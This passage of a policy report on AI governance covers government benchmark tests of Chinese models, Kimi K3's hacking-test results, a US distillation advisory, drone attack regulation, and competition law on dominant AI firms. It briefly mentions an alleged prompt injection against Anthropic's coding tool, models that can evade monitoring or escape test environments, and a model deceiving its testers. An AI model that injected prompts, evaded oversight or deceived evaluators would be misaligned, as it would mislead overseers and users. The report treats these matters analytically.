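| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Advanced science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
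| Three mathematics competitions | 96% to 100% | 92% to 95% | 96% to 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, the method predicts a chance of about 93% for GPT-5.5 and about 76% for Opus 4.6.

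CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a gap of only about two months. The gap is widest on hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles. This may be because DeepSeek tuned its model for well-known public tests, though the mathematics tests couldn't have revealed a large gap, since nearly every model gets top marks on them. The eight-month figure is an average over the subjects CAISI selected, and a buyer who needs help with mathematics would notice little difference.

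In the evaluation, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. A warning is most useful before the weights are public, because nobody can recall them afterward.

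One test asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven.

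The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) takes the model's single success in the simulation as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

The ranking could mislead people about which model is most dangerous. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it even though it is the weaker model. Moonshot deliberately limited the cyberattack ability of its next version, released in October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). It's unclear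 whether the evaluation influenced that decision.

### Can a government judge its own companies' rivals?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", GovConExec reports. CAISI was much more careful, saying that its results were preliminary, its methods had known limitations, and it wasn't endorsing any model or asserting that one was superior (MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*). The tests can show that one model scored higher than another, but not that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

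The choice of what to measure can also be political. In a later evaluation of another Kimi model, CAISI scored how often answers from several models, including GPT-5, matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. This is useful to buyers who worry about censorship, but it covers only one government's talking points, so it can't show whether a model is biased toward another government.

None of this shows that the scores are wrong. Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek V4 and repeat the public tests, and Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 study makes that study harder to dismiss as American marketing. But CAISI keeps PortBench private to stop developers from training on it, so a foreign developer has to take the PortBench result on trust. An independent laboratory in a third country could check such tests without making them public.

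### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale. The six Chinese companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts distillation as a legitimate research method but objects to the scale and to how the companies got access, for example by using proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies also said MiniMax had used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

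There is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, then trained an Alibaba model on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University (2026).

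China's Commerce Ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it. In July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

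The main dispute is over how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design matter too. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress (Just Security).

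In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains why distillation may matter less than it used to. A developer mostly uses a stronger model's answers at the start of the later stages of training, as a first set of good examples for its own model. This helps most in subjects where the model is weak. The developer then spends a long time filtering data and doing reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and getting scored. This work now accounts for more of the final performance, and using an expensive American model throughout it would cost too much. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also considers distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

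Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it could only have contributed to later versions. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, writing before the advisory, thought Fable 5 was too recent to have had any effect. The agencies may have account records that Lambert hadn't seen, but records of questions and answers can show only how much data a company collected, not how much the data improved the model.

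Training the same model with and without the distilled data would give better evidence. Another test would be whether the gap widens after American companies block the accounts. But the US government also announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November 2026, so it would be hard to tell which measure had widened the gap.

The agencies recommended that American developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could interfere with independent testing. An evaluator who opens a new account and immediately sends thousands of prompts looks much like a distiller, and might unknowingly grade altered answers. Developers could exempt evaluators who identify themselves, but they could then also make their models behave better for those evaluators.

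### Private regulators for commercial drones

Clark and Hadfield illustrate their proposal for licensed private regulators with the example of attacks on the software that commercial drones use to interpret camera images. An attacker who altered a sign or a landing marker might send a delivery drone to the wrong place.

The government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum frequency of successful attacks. A national aviation agency or individual cities could do this, and the cities might recognize each other's licenses. Private regulators would then apply for a license and present evidence that their methods achieve the outcome. Anyone who sells or uses commercial drones would need software from a developer that a licensed regulator oversees.

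A regulator might train a client's model on altered images so that it learns to resist them, or use mathematical methods to prove that small changes can't fool it. It could also keep a collection of attacks secret from its clients and test each new model against them. Such protection is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work. Regulators would therefore compete to provide it at a lower cost, but not by letting more attacks succeed, because the government sets the limit on successful attacks for all of them.

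Suppose the limit is one successful attack per 100,000 flights, and two regulators have these invented results:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' flights in a year | 2 million | 1 million |
| Known successful attacks | 12 | 25 |
| Attacks per 100,000 flights | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Successes in 200 staged attacks by the government | 6 (3%) | 40 (20%) |

Regulator B is over the limit and could lose its license. The staged attacks matter because a low count of real ones could mislead. Victims may mistake an attack for an ordinary malfunction, or nobody may have tried one. Clark and Hadfield propose that governments test regulators with staged attacks, audit them and require data from them. A regulator's competitors would also have a reason to report it for cheating.

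Unlike catastrophes, attacks on drones are easy to stage, so officials could run hundreds in an empty field and compare the results. They would still need skilled attackers of their own and have to keep updating the tests as criminals invent new methods.

The market also needs enough clients. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three AI companies couldn't support several competing regulators, so the design might work for drones but not for frontier models. They would cap each regulator's market share and make it easy for clients to switch, for instance by requiring the old regulator to give the new one its test sets and results for that client. But that requirement would give regulators less reason to develop good secret tests, since rivals could get them for free.

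The government must also be willing to revoke a regulator's license. US regulators found it hard to stop relying on credit-rating agencies because so many financial rules depended on their ratings. Officials might similarly hesitate to suspend a licensed regulator that oversaw half of a country's delivery drones, because doing so could stop deliveries.

### One agency or several?

A single agency could end some of the confusion. The White House's task force is working on AI security without CISA, the official information-sharing center had no opening date in February, and it took three agencies to write one advisory. A single agency could also make better use of scarce experts, since someone who understands how a model attacks a network can help defend the network and assess a foreign model's hacking ability.

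In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to use existing agencies more fully. They wanted federal safety standards and independent tests, including tests of whether models can escape a restricted test environment (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

A combined agency's biggest problem would be getting companies to tell it about attacks, which they are less likely to do without legal protection. An earlier council for infrastructure operators let executives discuss incidents without fear that regulators or competition authorities would use what they said. The Department of Homeland Security's new council lacks that protection. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's security chief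 warns that the government must address the legal risks that stop companies from talking.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a better model because it protects companies from lawsuits for sharing threat data in approved ways, and largely bars regulators from using that data to punish a company's lawful activities. The law was close to expiring in November 2026, while the White House task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Renewing it would probably increase reporting more than creating a new agency would.

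An agency that both certifies AI models and receives confidential reports of attacks faces a conflict between keeping those reports secret and telling the public about flaws in certified models. If a report showed that attackers could hijack a certified model, the agency might suspend the certificate at once and publish the details after a fixed period, but developers would then be slower to report attacks. It would be safer for one body to receive the reports and another to certify models using evidence it gathers itself.

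Foreign models raise a similar problem. An agency that received American developers' secrets, defended them against Chinese competitors and then graded those competitors' models would have little credibility abroad, even if its tests were fair. CISA and the NSA can warn American companies about distillation without claiming to be neutral. CAISI's scores are useful to foreign buyers only if those buyers trust them, so CAISI should publish its methods, let foreign developers respond, and apply the same tests to American models. Continuing to work with Britain and other governments would also help.

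## Competition authorities and dominant AI firms

Competition authorities deal with market power, while CAISI and the other security agencies deal with dangerous models and hostile users. The competition authorities are older and have much stronger legal powers. Most of their AI cases concern Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, because the larger companies can use their older businesses to gain an advantage in AI.

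### Defining the market

Nobody can calculate a market share without first deciding what belongs in the market. Suppose AI coding assistants cost $20 a month and the companies that sell them spend $8 a month to serve each subscriber. An authority would ask whether a single company that owned all the coding assistants could profitably raise the price by about 5%, to $21. Its profit per subscriber would rise from $12 to $13, so the increase would pay if fewer than one subscriber in 13 left. In general, the largest loss of customers it could afford is

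price increase ÷ (price increase + profit margin),

which here is 5 ÷ (5 + 60), or 7.7%. If more subscribers than that would switch to general chatbots, the market is wider than coding assistants, and the authority repeats the test with chatbots included.

This test works badly for products that people use for free, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority can instead ask whether users would leave if the answers got worse or carried more advertisements, but that is harder to measure. AI products also change quickly. In the Google search case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that chatbots and search engines overlap but that each has uses the other lacks (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

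### Measuring concentration and barriers to entry

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. For four invented companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A complete monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. If the two smallest companies in this example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10, or 400, so the merger would be presumed harmful.

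The index can miss important kinds of power. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, gives global cloud shares of about 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. These three contribute 1,421 points. The other 37% of the market could add at most 473, because no remaining company is bigger than Google. The total is therefore at most 1,894, and probably below 1,800, since many of the other providers are small. Yet the European Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave Amazon and Microsoft.

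Authorities look at barriers to entry as well as market share, because a high share without barriers may not last. OpenAI's early revenue lead over Anthropic, for example, did not last. In the Google search case, the court based its finding of monopoly power on Google's dominant share together with significant barriers to entry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

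The main barriers to entry in AI are in the supply chain. A new developer needs advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and usually rents them from a cloud company that may sell competing models. It also needs data, including records of what users ask and which answers they accept, and an established product collects more of these every day. It also has to reach customers, who may already have a rival's assistant on their phone or in their office software. A company that controls part of this supply chain can have power over AI developers even if its own model is mediocre.

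### Three legal regimes

| | US antitrust | EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company that gains or keeps a monopoly by excluding rivals | "Gatekeepers" that provide certain digital services, usually identified by size | Companies with substantial, entrenched power and strategic significance in a digital activity |
| Who decides | A court, usually after a trial | The European Commission | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) |
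| Time to decide | Years | 45 working days if the company passes the numerical test; about a year otherwise | Normally nine months |
| Rules that follow | Whatever the court orders in that case | Broadly the same duties for every gatekeeper | Requirements written for each company |
| Penalties | Court orders, including a breakup; private plaintiffs can claim triple damages | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and more for repeated violations | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

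Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. To win a monopolization case, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power, which courts seldom find at market shares below about two thirds, and that it used improper methods to get or keep that power. This protects companies that made a better product, but the process is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the remedies in that case took effect in February 2026.

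The DMA avoids this delay by imposing duties on gatekeepers before anyone proves harm. For example, gatekeepers must let users move their data elsewhere, and they can't favor their own products in search rankings. Companies that pass the numerical test can argue that they aren't gatekeepers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), an April review of the DMA, the Commission had received 15 such requests and accepted seven outright. The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it fails the numerical test, but only after a market investigation.

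In Britain, the CMA must look at least five years ahead when it decides whether to designate a company. It must find that the company's power is both substantial and entrenched, and that it has strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses depend on it. The company's turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic would both exceed the worldwide threshold if they kept up their late-2026 revenues for a full year. A designation lasts five years and lets the CMA write rules for that particular company. These rules should fit better than the EU's common list, but the CMA has to design them separately for each company.

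### Would ChatGPT count as a gatekeeper?

ChatGPT's search feature had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI published that figure under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on matters such as illegal content. On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under that law, which has a threshold of 45 million monthly users (The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The DMA also uses the figure of 45 million, but has other requirements:

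| DMA numerical test | How ChatGPT's search feature does |
|---|---|
| The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or was worth at least €75 billion in the last one | Passes easily on value, since investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025 |
| At least 45 million monthly EU end users in each of the last three financial years | Now has about 3.5 times as many as it needs, but hasn't had them for long enough |
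| At least 10,000 yearly EU business users in each of those years | Probably passes for recent years, because for a search engine these are the businesses whose websites it indexes |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search at the end of October 2024. Its first three full years will be 2025, 2026 and 2027, so it probably can't pass the numerical test until early 2028.

The result could differ if the Commission treated ChatGPT as a "virtual assistant", another category in the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million figure covers only search, a small part of how people use ChatGPT. The whole chatbot is older and has more users, so it might meet the thresholds earlier. But an assistant's business users are the developers who offer software through it, and it is less clear that ChatGPT had 10,000 of those in the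 EU three years ago. By April, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

Some companies and groups that answered the Commission's consultation wanted a period shorter than three years because AI changes so fast. The Commission kept the rule, partly because it can investigate a company that doesn't meet it. It can also impose a limited set of duties on a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. That power seems well suited to ChatGPT, although the Commission had never used it as of April. Caution is reasonable because an assistant with 159 million users could still lose them quickly if switching is easy.

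### The Google search remedies

The most important American competition case about AI began as a case about search. Google handled about 90% of US search queries and paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that these agreements had illegally maintained a monopoly. By the time he chose remedies a year later, chatbots had become a competitive threat to search engines, and he didn't want Google to use the same methods against chatbots.

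The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists the main terms of the ruling. Google can't make exclusive deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and can't tie payments to keeping any of them on a device for more than a year. It must also share some search data with certain competitors and sell them search results and text ads while they build their own. The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban all payments to companies such as Apple.

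The parties then argued over which AI products the order covered. The government's definition would have covered anything that used generative AI, including features in Google Photos and Gmail. Mehta limited the definition to products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. This includes Gemini and ChatGPT, but not an AI tool that only edits pictures.

A competitor that wants Google's data has to meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete. Google wanted competitors to requalify every year. The government called this "unnecessary red tape" and proposed auditing competitors if they gave cause for suspicion. Judge Mehta agreed with Google, and expected the yearly check to be easy for established competitors such as Microsoft and OpenAI. He reasoned that an audit finds misuse only after it has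 happened, when a careless company might already have exposed users' data. The same reasoning supports checking AI systems before release.

Google had not yet been required to hand over any data by May 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A five-member technical committee still had to settle the license terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for competitors. That autumn, Google complained that enforcers were demanding more than the judge had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

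Both the US government and Google have appealed in the Google search case. The government wants a higher court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google disputes the finding that it broke the law. They jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company. Dominant AI developers therefore have more reason to expect restrictions on their contracts than a breakup.

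### AI cases in Brussels and London

On July 16, 2026, the EU ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to rival AI companies (ABC News, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Both duties come from the DMA, so the Commission didn't have to prove a new violation first. Rijo reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) that search engines and AI chatbots can get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of the distinct queries from the data. Rare queries are valuable to a small competitor because it seldom sees them, but they are also more likely to identify a person.

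In late September Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Data sharing is due to start in January 2027.

The Commission brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA on December 8. Neither had met the numerical thresholds. Cloud companies sell mainly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission relied on the two companies' size, their customers' difficulty in switching, and their leading position over nearly two decades. It also found that heavy investment in AI was strengthening that position. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's duties were written with cloud computing in mind. A separate investigation is examining whether the DMA needs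 new ones.

The European Commission is using ordinary competition law for conduct that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) doesn't cover. It is separately investigating Google's use of online content for AI and Meta's policy of keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. The WhatsApp case shows how control of distribution can matter more than the quality of a model, since people can't choose a better assistant if they can't reach it.

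In Britain, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA promised to keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those summaries without disappearing from ordinary search.

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on October 16, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and the CMA must decide by February 13, 2027. The concerns include bundling, barriers to switching and whether rivals can compete with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026). An office that already pays for Word and Outlook might use Copilot because it is there, even if another assistant is better. But an assistant built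 into a word processor is convenient, so a ban on bundling could make the product worse for some customers. Requiring Microsoft to give other assistants the same access to documents as Copilot would avoid much of that harm.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

Competition authorities normally examine a merger before it happens, but cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers without buying them. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. They received rights to a share of revenue or profits, some rights to be consulted or to control certain decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their partners'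 cloud services.

The FTC's staff identified three possible harms: other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the partners might find it harder to switch, and the cloud companies might learn things that their competitors couldn't. The staff didn't conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Such harms would be hard to find with the concentration index, because a cloud company and a model developer compete in different markets. For example, Amazon could buy part of Anthropic without changing any company's share of the model market.

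The partnerships have since become less exclusive. In October 2025, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon a week later. That November, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

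A developer with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to control. But the same few companies now supply, hold stakes in and compete with one another, which gives them more ways to learn each other's plans and less reason to compete hard. The CMA examined the earlier deals under merger law and closed all three cases without a full investigation, the last in March 2025. Under merger law, regulators mostly assess whether one company has gained influence over another, so the law is poorly suited to networks of minority stakes and supply contracts.

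### A specialist regulator for dominant companies

Some American legislators have proposed giving oversight of dominant technology firms to a new agency. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have created a five-member bipartisan commission to supervise online platforms on competition, privacy and other matters. The largest platforms would have needed a license to operate, which the commission could have revoked for repeated, serious misconduct.

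The Warren-Graham bill would require a license only from companies that were already very large, so the cost would not fall on new competitors. The license that Altman had requested two months earlier would depend on a model's capability, so a small company could need one. The bill's main weakness is that revoking a license would also harm the public. If the commission shut down a search engine that most of the country used, businesses and schools would suffer at once. Companies would know that the commission was unlikely to do this, so it would probably have to rely mainly on fines and orders to change particular practices.

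Another 2023 bill, from Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, would have created a Federal Digital Platform Commission and let it designate "systemically important" platforms for stricter rules. The bill defined platforms to include companies whose products mainly generate content with algorithms, so it could have covered chatbots. A council of technical experts, company representatives and others would have proposed standards. Congress passed neither bill.

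The newer AI bills contain much less about market power. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would license safety assessors but would not police dominance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act includes damage to economic competition among the harms its testing program would study, but gives the program no power to prevent it. Warren and a Republican colleague, Eric Schmitt, have proposed a narrower measure that would require the Pentagon to buy AI and cloud services competitively. It could be quite effective for its scope, because a large government contract can help a smaller developer survive.

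A specialist agency could build up knowledge that a judge has to learn anew in each case, and it could act before a market closes to new competitors. The CMA's digital markets unit shows that an existing competition authority can do the same if the legislature gives it new powers. Extending its powers would be quicker than creating an agency and would keep competition decisions separate from safety certification.

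### Do certification costs protect the largest companies?

Compliance often costs small companies proportionately more than large ones. If certification cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.006% of Anthropic's October run rate, but 10% of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million. If customers also insist on the certificate, some startups will sell themselves to a larger company or never be founded.

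The best-known evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share relative to other suppliers.

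A website owner who isn't sure which suppliers comply has a reason to keep the best-known ones, and a hospital choosing an AI system might favor well-known suppliers for the same reason. But the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, and an effect remained only among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinized most. The GDPR also covered almost every business that handled personal data, while the FRONTIER Act would impose its expensive duties only on developers that meet revenue and spending tests. The study is therefore better evidence about certificates for ordinary AI products, such as hiring software, than about audits of frontier developers.

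Thomas similarly argues that joining the proposed self-regulator would cost a tiny amount compared with frontier-scale computing. Thomas also expects developers that join a voluntary scheme early to gain an advantage in setting its norms, which is a less visible way for rules to favor incumbents.

In 1980, a committee proposed that the US electrical code allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the company could be liable under antitrust law. Rules on who can vote on an AI standard therefore matter at least as much as the price of a certificate.

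Certification can also help new companies. Without it, a hospital may trust only brands it already knows, and a startup has no cheap way to prove that its product is safe. This benefit depends on customers trusting the certificate and on incumbents being held to the same standard. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, says the EU's order on search data falls short on the second condition. Competitors that license the data must pass external audits, but nobody outside Google will audit the cost and filtering figures that Google reports (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). An AI law could avoid this mistake by auditing large companies first and subsidizing tests for small ones.

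### Should rivals get an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety?

Suppose two developers discover that their newest models can evade monitoring, and each would need three months to fix the problem. Neither wants to delay alone and lose customers to the other. They could agree to wait together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel.

A good motive might not protect AI developers that agree to limit their progress. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978. It held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful, because only Congress can make that choice. OpenAI's suggestion that developers set common limits on their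 own progress could face the same objection.

Most safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk than agreements on prices or release dates. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common technical standards against the harm, and competitors can share a warning about a security flaw without discussing prices or release dates. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities without a new antitrust exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, as long as Congress keeps it in force. That exemption probably wouldn't cover a finding that a model had deceived its testers.

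Still, lawyers can discourage cooperation that is legal. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less to rely on. The September accord encourages six companies to write standards together, but a president's encouragement doesn't change antitrust law.

The argument against a broad exemption is that competitors can also agree to be less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had discussed technical matters for years, and much of that discussion was legitimate. But they also agreed on the size of the cleaning-fluid tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. AI developers with an exemption could similarly agree on a weak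 test and call it an industry standard.

Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination as part of a supervised self-regulator. Until then, Thomas would use the Defense Production Act, which protects participants only if the Attorney General first finds that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

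A narrow exemption could follow that example. It would cover shared warnings and tests but not prices or customers, require officials to attend the meetings, and expire after a few years. Instead of exempting a joint delay, the government could order all the developers to wait. A company that obeys a valid order generally doesn't need an antitrust exemption, and the order would also apply to competitors that never joined the agreement.
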